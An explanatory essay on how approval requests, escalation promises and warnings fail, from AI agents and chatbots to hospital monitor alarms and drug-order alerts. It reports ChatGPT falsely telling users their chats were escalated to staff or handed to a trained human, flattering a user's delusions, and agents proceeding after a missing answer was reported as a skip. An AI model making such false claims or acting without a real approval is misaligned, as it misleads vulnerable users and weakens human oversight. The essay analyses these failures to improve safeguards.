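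The time limit should reflect how long people take to find and judge an answer. Sixty seconds was too short for the Claude Code user who had to consult documentation. In October Anthropic extended the expiry time of some Slack confirmation cards from 10 minutes to 30. It makes sense to start the clock when the request appears on the reviewer's screen and pause it while they are typing. A separate limit can catch requests that never appear.

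A reviewer may also answer after the time limit. Cursor's users filled in cards that looked active but no longer worked. Once a backup answers or the request expires, the system should close every remaining copy of the request and explain why. It should not quietly accept an approval that arrives hours later, because the action may no longer be safe. For example, if someone has started using the table that an agent wanted to delete, the agent needs to ask again.

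The infrastructure also has to allow for the wait. On one of Amazon's agent platforms, a badly written program can stop responding to the platform's health checks while it waits for a reviewer. AWS warns that the platform ends the session after 15 minutes without a response to these checks. If the designer has given the reviewer an hour to answer, the session may end before the answer arrives.

### No answer, skipped and refused

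A refusal means a person considered an action and said no, so the agent should drop it and not look for another way to get the same result. A skip means the person saw a question and chose not to answer it. The agent can then reasonably use its judgement on a matter of preference, but a skip doesn't authorise a deletion. When there is no answer, the agent has learned nothing about what the person wants, and the person may never have seen the request.

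When nobody answered, Cursor's software reported a skip, which gave the agent a false reason to continue. Claude Code correctly reported that nobody had responded, but then told the model to proceed. An agent therefore needs both an accurate signal and a suitable rule for what to do next.

Treating no answer as a refusal is safer because the action doesn't happen, but the agent may abandon work that the user wanted, or report that the user objected to it. Counting absent reviewers as refusals also distorts approval rates. Agents can also miss an answer that the user did give. In *AskQuestion*, lincos submitted answers in Cursor, but the agent received a message that the user had interrupted the question.

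To keep these cases apart, the software can send the agent a status separately from the answer, such as "answered", "skipped", "refused", "timed out" or "could not be displayed". The agent can then retry a request that failed to display, pass on one that timed out, and respect a refusal. Anthropic made a small change of this kind on 23 October. If a connected service asks the user something during an unattended session and the request times out, Claude now learns that no answer came and that it should not repeat the request.

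Cursor chose not to add a separate message for timeouts, on the grounds that version 3.10 had removed the cause of false skips. That works only if no other fault produces an empty result. A user who reproduced the bug in *Questionnaire timeout falsely treated as “skipped”; multi-chat rollback affects other chats* called a distinct message the most valuable fix, because it would let the agent stop and wait instead of guessing. The message would still be a useful safeguard, since Cursor's staff had already announced the end of false skips in June, while users were still getting them.

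## Chatbots that said a person had been told

Cursor's software gave its agent a false report about the user. In 2025 OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, falsely told one man that OpenAI's staff would review his conversation, and another that a trained person was taking over. OpenAI has confirmed that ChatGPT could not send the first man's conversation to staff for review, and a lawsuit alleges that it could not hand the second man's conversation over to a person.

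### Allan Brooks asks for a review

Allan Brooks, who runs a small business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which Brooks's lawyers filed against OpenAI, alleges that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. At its urging he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others. When he heard nothing back, ChatGPT told him it was because his discoveries were so serious. He stopped believing in the theory after describing it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which said the chance of it being true was close to zero.

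Brooks then wanted ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he demanded proof, it wrote that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full transcripts with Brooks's permission. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler had worked at the company for four years but still found ChatGPT's messages so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had gained this ability since he left. It had not. ChatGPT also can't tell whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation, according to Adler's analysis as summarised in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* (Landymore).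 ChatGPT's claim would therefore have been a guess even if one of those systems had flagged Brooks's messages.

Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support team. By his lawyers' account, it took several emails to get past the automated replies and reach a person. One agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards", but Adler found that the replies were mostly generic and included advice on personalisation settings. Nobody passed the case to the Trust & Safety team, where ChatGPT had claimed to send it.

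OpenAI had tools that might have caught the problem earlier. Adler ran one long conversation through classifiers (programs that label text) that OpenAI had developed and published in research with MIT. They marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Adler told Nolan that this signal was disconnected from the rest of the company's safety process. The figures come from a single conversation and don't measure how often the classifiers would flag harmless chats, so they aren't enough to judge how useful an alarm based on the classifiers would be.

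### The handover message in the Shamblin case

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate, died by suicide in July 2025. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera of CNN (2025) reviewed nearly 70 pages of his last conversation with ChatGPT and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages. In early July, after Shamblin sent a message that suggested he was at risk, ChatGPT replied that it was "letting a human take over from here", and described that human as trained. When Shamblin asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT answered that it couldn't, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became heavy.

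ChatGPT made the same promise on the night he died. His parents' lawsuit alleges that the promised feature does not appear to exist. ChatGPT did not give him the number of a crisis line, which could have connected him to a person, until he wrote again.

The parents say OpenAI's design choices encouraged their son's death, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) lists the false handover among those choices in its summary of the suit. OpenAI told CNN that it was reviewing the filings and that an October 2025 update had improved how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards real-world support. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) approved handling 12 cases against OpenAI together, including Brooks's and the Shamblins', and paused them until a judge could take charge. The order does not rule on whether the allegations are true.

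It is unclear where the handover message came from. ChatGPT said the message appears automatically, but the model may have made that up too. The wording was similar on two nights, weeks apart, so it could be a fixed safety message or a habit the model learned in training. If the message was fixed, somebody at OpenAI approved a promise to hand users over to a person when there was no service to do it.

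### Why the sentence comes so easily

A language model writes replies that fit the conversation and resemble the text it learned from. Customer-service staff often write that they have escalated a case, so that is a likely reply to an upset person who demands escalation. To actually contact someone, the model has to produce a request to a tool, such as one that opens a ticket, and the harness has to carry it out. If the developer has connected no such tool, telling the person that the case has been escalated has no effect outside the chat.

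A false claim that a person has been told is harder to detect than a lost request, which may stay pending in the sender's log. No request was sent, so there is nothing to log and no error to report, and the user sees what looks like a confirmation. Asking the chatbot to check doesn't help, because the same process that wrote the false claim also writes the answer. When Brooks demanded proof, the chatbot made a more detailed false claim.

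A false assurance brings no help, so it does harm if it persuades even a few people to stop looking for help. How often this happens is unknown. Brooks kept emailing OpenAI, and nobody knows what Shamblin would have done without the message. But the chatbot told him to "hang tight", which is dangerous advice for someone in a crisis if nobody is coming.

The remedy is to have the harness, not the model, confirm an escalation. It would display "a person has received this" only after the receiving system returns a receipt, ideally with a reference number and an expected reply time. A chatbot without an escalation tool should say that it can't alert anyone and give the contact details of a service that can. Developers can test for false claims by simulating long conversations in which a distressed user asks for a human, then comparing the chatbot's replies with the log of tool requests.

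Real handovers would require a large staff. Tech Justice Law Project cites OpenAI's estimate, from October 2025, that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That is 1.2 million people a week. If a trained person spent ten minutes on each, that would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff, before allowing for night shifts, languages or repeat conversations. This helps explain why chatbot companies direct people to existing crisis lines, but it doesn't excuse promising a handover that doesn't happen.

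### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, around the time Brooks was trying to reach someone at OpenAI, the company's staff were discussing another user, Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose account its systems had found without any request. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, automated moderation had flagged conversations describing gun violence scenarios. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it identified the account through both automated tools and human investigators.

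OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The company's test was an "imminent and credible risk", according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not meet this test and closed the account without contacting the police. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar killed eight people on 10 February 2026: two relatives at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. The attacker also died.

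Accounts differ on how strongly staff objected. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* describes employees raising concerns. A lawsuit in California alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI responds that its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning".

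Either way, people at OpenAI read the warning and discussed it. The internal channel worked up to the point where they had to decide whether to tell the police, and the rule for that decision set a high threshold. If they had reported it, a police officer would also have had to notice the report, assess it and act in time.

Closing the account did little to reduce the danger. CIPPIC notes that Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through other accounts. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting, once the attacker's name was public. A ban can make a dangerous user harder to track unless the company can recognise the same person under a new account.

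### How sure to be before calling the police

With hindsight the decision looks wrong, but OpenAI's reviewers had to choose without knowing what would follow. A simple rule for that choice is to refer a user when

(chance the threat is real) × (chance police can prevent it) × (harm prevented) > (chance it is not real) × (harm of a needless police visit)

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit, and police can prevent half of the attacks they hear about. The company should then refer anyone whose chance of attacking exceeds about 0.2%. If the attack is only 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 2%. Both are far below the chance at which most people would call a threat credible. Imminence matters only because it affects what the police can do. The weights are invented, but the threshold is low whenever the possible harm is very large.

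A second lawsuit supports the case for a lower threshold. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman's allegation that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account over activity it had labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". She alleges that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although the chat logs named people he was targeting. Police later arrested him on charges that included bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is accurate, a person again saw the warning, but it never reached the people named in the chats.

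The same arithmetic also supports the case against. At a threshold of 0.2%, police would make about 500 needless visits for every real threat among the borderline cases. Some of those visits would be to novelists, people making dark jokes, or people whose accounts someone else had used to type a threat. The formula also leaves out privacy. In *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, Kitson (2026) sets the responsibility to report threats against the duty to protect confidentiality. If people expect a chatbot to report them, some who need help will stop mentioning their thoughts, and the company won't be able to direct them to anyone who could help.

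Police visits can also go badly. Nolan recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with serious mental illness who had developed delusions about ChatGPT. His father called the police in April 2025 after an altercation, hoping they would get him a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot and killed him. Even a calm visit may achieve nothing. In June 2025, five weeks before Zane Shamblin died, his father asked police to check on him. Officers broke down the door when he didn't answer, and he said he had been wearing noise-cancelling headphones. In both cases, the police were called by a relative who knew far more about the person than a reviewer at OpenAI could learn from a chat log.

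These cases support having more than one threshold. Weak evidence could justify a second human review, a search for linked accounts or a message from a crisis service, while a police referral should require stronger evidence. In their suit, the Shamblins ask for one intermediate step, a duty to notify a user's emergency contact. That would often be gentler than a police visit, but it could expose a user whose emergency contact is the person they fear.

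### What had changed by late 2026

OpenAI announced changes to its referral rules two days after its representatives met Canadian ministers in Ottawa. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026) dates the announcement to 26 February, 16 days after the attack. O'Leary, an OpenAI representative, said the company "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it found the account now, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*.

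On 30 October OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a tiny number for a service that already had 800 million weekly users a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline, so readers can't tell from the figure how much difference the new rules made. OpenAI also didn't publish what police found, which is needed to calculate the referrals' positive predictive value. It plans to start publishing regular safety reports in early 2027.

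The same announcement covered changes to ChatGPT, due to begin rolling out within weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT would give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks and answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI was also working on stricter limits for users it predicts are under 18, and on letting ChatGPT end conversations fixated on violence. These measures restrict what a dangerous user can get from the chatbot but don't, by themselves, bring in a person.

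It is still unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to warn. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. No court had ever applied the duty at the centre of that case to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). On 7 December OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). A court could accept that argument and still let the stalking victim's claim proceed, since she alleges that the chats named specific targets.

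In its defence, OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Each reply may have been right, but they went only to the attacker. Repeated refusals could trigger a human review, although reviewers would also have to sort through many users who were refused but had harmless purposes.

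## Hospital alarms and drug-order warnings

In hospitals, warnings usually reach someone qualified. A heart monitor sounds at the bedside, and a warning about a drug dose appears on the screen of the doctor who ordered the drug. But staff get too many warnings, and most need no action.

In 2010 a patient at a prestigious US medical centre died after several low-heart-rate alarms, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. A year later the Boston Globe identified more than 200 deaths over five years in which staff did not respond properly to monitor alarms, according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a patient-safety site funded by the US government.

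### One month in five intensive care units

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive care units of the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month, and their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. About 1.15 million concerned heart rhythm, 610,000 a vital sign outside its limits, and 790,000 technical problems such as a noisy signal.

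Most of these alarms were silent text messages on a screen, because UCSF had limited sound to the alarms it considered important. That still left 381,560 audible alarms, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

Four nurse researchers examined 12,671 audible heart-rhythm alarms of six types to find out how many were false. They compared the heart trace with other evidence. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the patient's blood pressure still rose and fell with each beat. When pairs of researchers judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false. The rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat.

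One patient produced 45% of the alarms in this sample, which could skew the average, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. These figures apply only to the six types of rhythm alarm, because the researchers did not check the other 2.5 million alarms.

Many true alarms needed no treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal but often stops by itself, and guidelines at the time advised treating it in hospital only if it lasted at least 30 seconds or caused symptoms. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Only 12 of these were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, including three who had do-not-resuscitate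 orders.

These are historical figures from one hospital using one manufacturer's monitors, and UCSF changed some of its settings as a result. The figures are still useful because the researchers recorded the signals behind the alarms and could work out the causes.

### Limits, movement and repetition

A monitor raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit, but a limit that suits most patients can be wrong for a particular one. One UCSF patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that staff already knew about. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The hospital's standard upper limit was 130, so the monitor raised 15,433 alarms for a fast heart rate over six days. It raised another 15,296 for the fibrillation, bringing the total to 211 an hour. A nurse could have prevented most of these alarms by raising the limit to 150 and switching the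 fibrillation alarm to a silent message.

The same case shows how repeated alarms inflate the total. Staff need to know when atrial fibrillation starts, because they may have to slow the heart, and when it ends, because of the risk of stroke. They don't need thousands of alarms in between.

Poor sensor contact was a minor cause of the false rhythm alarms. A dried-out or loose electrode can distort the heart trace, but only 9% of these alarms came with a poor signal. Brief movement during an otherwise good signal seemed to cause many more. When a patient brushes their teeth, for example, the motion can look like a deadly rhythm on most of the trace.

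The monitors collected seven leads, or views of the heart's electrical activity, but the software did not use all of them to detect heartbeats. In 91% of the false stopped-heart alarms that the researchers checked, at least one lead showed a heartbeat. The patient who produced 45% of the sample had weak signals in six leads and an adequate one in the seventh. Staff could also miss a heartbeat, because the bedside screen showed only two leads.

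Busy staff also had to remember to turn on some settings. The monitors had a mode for patients with pacemakers that helped the software avoid mistaking paced beats for a dangerous rhythm, but staff had switched it on for only a third of the patients who needed it. Drew and colleagues suggested that the monitor should prompt staff when an alarm keeps repeating, for instance to consider raising the limit. One such prompt could prevent thousands of alarms.

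### Timing nurses on camera

Staff who hear hundreds of alarms that require no action might respond more slowly to the next one. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) tested this at a children's hospital. They placed up to six cameras in a patient's room and recorded 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half in intensive care and half on a general ward, for 210 hours in total.

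Reviewers watched the recordings and counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led to treatment or a consultation at the bedside, or if it should have done so but staff missed or misread it. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ward were not actionable.

The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window, and compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half of the alarms and to 90% of them.

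| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, 90% | Ward, half | Ward, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, every measure got worse as the number of earlier alarms increased. On the ward, the typical response was no slower in the group with the most alarms, but the slowest responses were much slower. An average would partly hide those long delays, which are the most likely to matter in an emergency.

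This link doesn't prove that the earlier alarms caused the delay. A patient whose monitor keeps sounding may differ from other patients in age or illness, and the nurse may be slow because she is busy with someone else. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and four said this made them respond faster.

Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the group's next, larger study covered 100 children on one unit in 2014 and 2015, and that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. This time the researchers accounted for several influences at once, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time.

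Response times did vary with other factors. Nurses took about 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They took 3.5 minutes if they had one patient and 10.6 if they had more than two. They took 5.5 minutes if the child had already had an alarm that needed treatment, and 10.7 otherwise. They were slower when family members were in the room, perhaps because a parent would call for help. They also slowed a little with each hour of their shift, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

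The 2017 result weakens the case that a burst of useless alarms slows a nurse's next response. It can't rule out an effect that builds up more slowly, because all the nurses worked on a unit where almost every alarm was useless, and two hours may be too short to show what years of alarms do. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in half the time of the others, 4.4 minutes against 8.8. They may not yet have learned to ignore alarms, or may have been less able to tell which could wait. To separate these explanations, a hospital would have to randomly assign different alarm settings to similar units and follow the staff for months.

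### When a slow response makes sense

A nurse can't check every alarm. In the 2017 study, there were about 235 alarms for each actionable one, so at one minute per check, a nurse would spend nearly four hours to find one child who needed help. Alarms averaged 21 per hour for each patient, so checking every alarm for three such patients would take all of a nurse's time.

Nurses therefore have to choose among alarms, and there is some evidence that they choose well. The Philadelphia hospital reports that its nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and concludes that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms mattered. This finding rests on at most 50 alarms. It may also overstate the nurses' skill, since one sign that an alarm was actionable is that a nurse acted on it.

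Nurses can reasonably use the type of alarm to decide which ones to answer. In the 2015 study, 39% of low-oxygen alarms in intensive care were actionable, compared with 1% of heart-rate alarms. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), which observed nurses at work, found that they also relied on clinical details and context about the patient. Treatment was judged necessary in only 7% of the responses observed.

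*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), a more recent Swedish study, found a similar pattern in 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to high-severity alarms by one second, while only about five extra slowed the response to low-severity alarms by as much. The two busier departments averaged about 120 alarms an hour, so doubling that number would add about one second to high-severity responses and 25 seconds to low-severity ones. This looks more like staff prioritising serious alarms than general indifference. But confirming an alarm shows only that someone noticed it, not that they treated the patient.

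Nurses can choose which alarms to answer only if they can tell them apart before responding. On the wards in the 2015 study, an alarm also sent a text message to the nurse's phone with the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse in another room could not tell from the message whether a child had stopped breathing or kicked off a sensor. The message would have been far more useful if it had included the type of alarm and the latest reading. Even a good rule for choosing which alarms to answer will sometimes fail, because a patient whose last 50 alarms were false can still have a cardiac arrest.

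### Warnings that doctors click through

When a doctor enters a drug order, the hospital's software checks it for problems such as an excessive dose, an allergy or a dangerous combination with another drug. If it finds one, it may display a warning that the doctor must accept or override before continuing. This resembles an approval prompt, except that the person proposes the action and the software checks it. The doctor still decides whether to go ahead, but is judging their own order and usually wants to get on with the next task.

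Doctors override most drug-order warnings. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%, a range that researchers still cited a decade later. The review covers software that is now at least 20 years old, and its studies counted different kinds of warning. A high override rate is not necessarily a bad sign, since even careful doctors will override irrelevant warnings.

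The harm comes from the few overrides that are mistakes, and finding those requires checking what happened to the patients. PSNet's *Automated identification of antibiotic overdoses and adverse drug events* (2018) describes a study that matched overridden antibiotic warnings to records of the doses nurses gave. The investigators found overdoses that had reached patients and caused symptoms. They also used the data to identify useless warnings to remove.

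The reason people stop responding is less clear. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). One is overload, in which clinicians have too much to process and can't pick out the useful alerts. The other is that any alert loses its effect as people get used to it. A hospital should send fewer alerts if the cause is overload, but if the cause is familiarity, it might instead retire old alerts or change how they look.

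The researchers examined the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The software showed them about 326,000 drug warnings and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. A typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

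The number of patients clinicians saw made no measurable difference to how likely they were to accept a reminder. But each extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting any one of them. That likelihood also fell by 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

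If the first of these effects is causal, adding reminders can reduce the amount of recommended care that patients get. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the acceptance rate drops to 14% and the number accepted to 0.56. With five, the number accepted drops to 0.49.

Familiarity alone did not explain the pattern, because acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over the following months. But six is a small number, and in an earlier study, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues also compared clinicians without changing anyone's alerts, so other differences between the clinicians may account for part of the result. For example, nurse practitioners were more than four times as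 likely as doctors to accept a drug warning, and Ancker and colleagues could not explain why.

Some people never trust the alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant said the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them and therefore felt no fatigue. Another described dismissing an alert because it appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. Doctors might respond better if the same alert appeared when they were making the relevant decision.

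### Thirty-nine tablets

In 2013, UCSF's intensive care units produced 2.5 million alarms in a month. That same year, its children's hospital gave a 16-year-old 39 tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one. He had a rare condition that made him prone to infections, and he took one tablet twice a day at home. The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* recounts that he had come in for a colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, a physician who worked at UCSF, traced the error in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*.

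The doctor's first order was correct. But the software had calculated the dose from the patient's weight, and the result did not quite match the size of a tablet. Following hospital policy, the pharmacist asked the doctor to enter the order again with a rounded dose.

The second time, she entered 160, the number of milligrams in one tablet, but the form was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and little on the screen drew attention to the unit. The software multiplied the dose by his weight, between 38 and 39 kilograms, so the order became about 38 and a half tablets instead of one.

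After she signed the order, an overdose warning appeared, and she clicked past it. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet, and this one looked much like the trivial warnings she saw all day. The pharmacist also clicked past a warning about the order. Each may have assumed that the other would catch a serious mistake. The pharmacy sent 39 individually wrapped tablets to the ward.

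The nurse who received the tablets had worked at the hospital for ten months. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office, it can have* (2016) reports that she thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the patient was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets, and he swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

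Alert fatigue explains why the doctor and pharmacist disregarded a correct warning. The nurse made the opposite mistake, automation bias, and trusted a machine over her own doubts. The scanner could confirm only that the drug, patient and dose matched the order, not that the order made sense, so its confirmation did not address her doubts. Her trust was understandable, because the scanner had been reliable before.

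The hospital had several checks, but they were not independent. Checks protect patients much less when each person relies on the one before. As an invented example, suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss one in ten errors of this kind. If each judges the order afresh, one error in 1,000 reaches a patient. But if the earlier approvals reassure the pharmacist and the nurse, and each misses half of the errors that get that far, one in 40 does.

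A more forceful warning might have prevented the overdose, such as one that blocked any order above ten times the usual dose until a second doctor confirmed it. A better order form might have made the warning unnecessary. Most patients take this drug in standard tablets, so the form could have defaulted to "one tablet". PSNet attributes most of the reduction in prescribing errors from electronic ordering to features such as standard doses and legible orders, and describes alerts as only modestly effective. Wachter told The World that he thinks computers make care safer overall and that he would avoid a hospital without them.

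Of the three, only the nurse handled the tablets, and only she is known to have had doubts. She needed someone who was free to answer her questions. A pharmacist on call for such questions would have helped her more than another scanner.

Clicking past a warning is only one way to bypass a medication safeguard, and may not be the most common. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analysed 583 reports of medication errors that involved overrides in 2013 and 2014. In 77% of them, staff had overridden an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked drug cupboard that normally releases a medicine only after a pharmacist has checked the order. Order-entry systems accounted for 8% and barcode scanners for a similar share. These shares are only a rough guide, because hospitals can report only the errors they notice, and a nurse who takes the wrong drug from a cabinet may be easier to spot than a doctor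 who clicks past a warning.

### What reduces alarms, and whether patients are safer

The simplest remedy is to silence alarms that never need treatment. After its study, UCSF did this for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a moderately fast heartbeat that patients usually tolerate well. It expected the change to prevent more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, about 1% of the total. A hospital would have to make many such changes before its nurses noticed a difference.

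Boston Medical Center made broader changes on a trial cardiac ward. It silenced many minor alarms, widened the heart-rate limits, and let nurses adjust the settings for individual patients. Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that audible alarms dropped by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and that no patient came to harm because of a missed alarm. But the trial had no comparison group, and it was too short and small to be likely to reveal a rare harm.

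The Boston team also made some alarms louder. It gave accelerated ventricular rhythm the highest priority so that nurses would look at it each time. Drew and colleagues objected that there was no reason to disturb staff over a rhythm that needs no treatment. UCSF had made the opposite choice, which follows the treatment guidelines. Boston's choice may still have been workable, because nurses can handle a few unnecessary alarms when their ward has removed most of the others.

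A short delay before alarms sound can eliminate many of them, because most problems that trigger alarms pass quickly. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a Kenyan newborn unit, recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Drew and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of oxygen alarms, which found that extending the delay from 5 to 15 seconds would have cut their number by 70%. That analysis used stored data, so it couldn't measure how the longer delay would have affected patients.

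Any delay in an alarm also delays the response to a real emergency. At UCSF, waiting ten seconds before reporting ventricular tachycardia would have removed 85% of the true alarms, nearly all of them for episodes that needed no treatment. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed more, but staff would have learned of 12 life-threatening episodes half a minute late.

An alarm that stops quickly may still have prompted a nurse to act. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2021), 67% of the low-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them. The records alone could not show whether the baby had recovered unaided or a nurse had turned up the oxygen. A hospital that assumes the babies recovered unaided, and so lengthens the delay before an alarm sounds, could remove alarms that nurses were using.

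Training helps nurses respond to alarms, but not enough by itself. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a 2021 study, tested a manual on handling alarms with intensive-care nurses. The share of alarms they handled effectively rose from 39% to 47%, where an effective response meant checking the cause and either dealing with it or telling a doctor. They still responded ineffectively to more than half, for example by silencing the alarm without investigating.

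Hospitals have tried ranking drug warnings by severity, requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding the serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress those a particular doctor is likely to ignore. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, found that each method had proved feasible only in single-site studies. Suppressing warnings needs particular care because a doctor may dismiss a warning that is correct, and software that learns from those dismissals could learn to hide a warning like the one at UCSF.

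New equipment can undo some of the progress. Hospitals have begun to use wearable sensors to monitor patients whose vital signs staff would once have checked every few hours. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, also from 2026, reviewed 48 studies of alerts from such devices. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some hospitals had turned the alarms off, or avoided using them, because earlier experience had exhausted their nurses.

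There is good evidence that hospitals can reduce alarms, but little that patients are safer as a result. This is partly because deaths from missed alarms are rare. If missed alarms killed one in 1,000 intensive-care patients and a programme halved that rate, UCSF's five units, which treated 461 patients in a month, would see five or six such deaths in a typical year before the change and about three after it. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. A convincing trial would need many hospitals, or a measure of harm that can be recorded more often than deaths, such as how long patients with a confirmed emergency wait for treatment.

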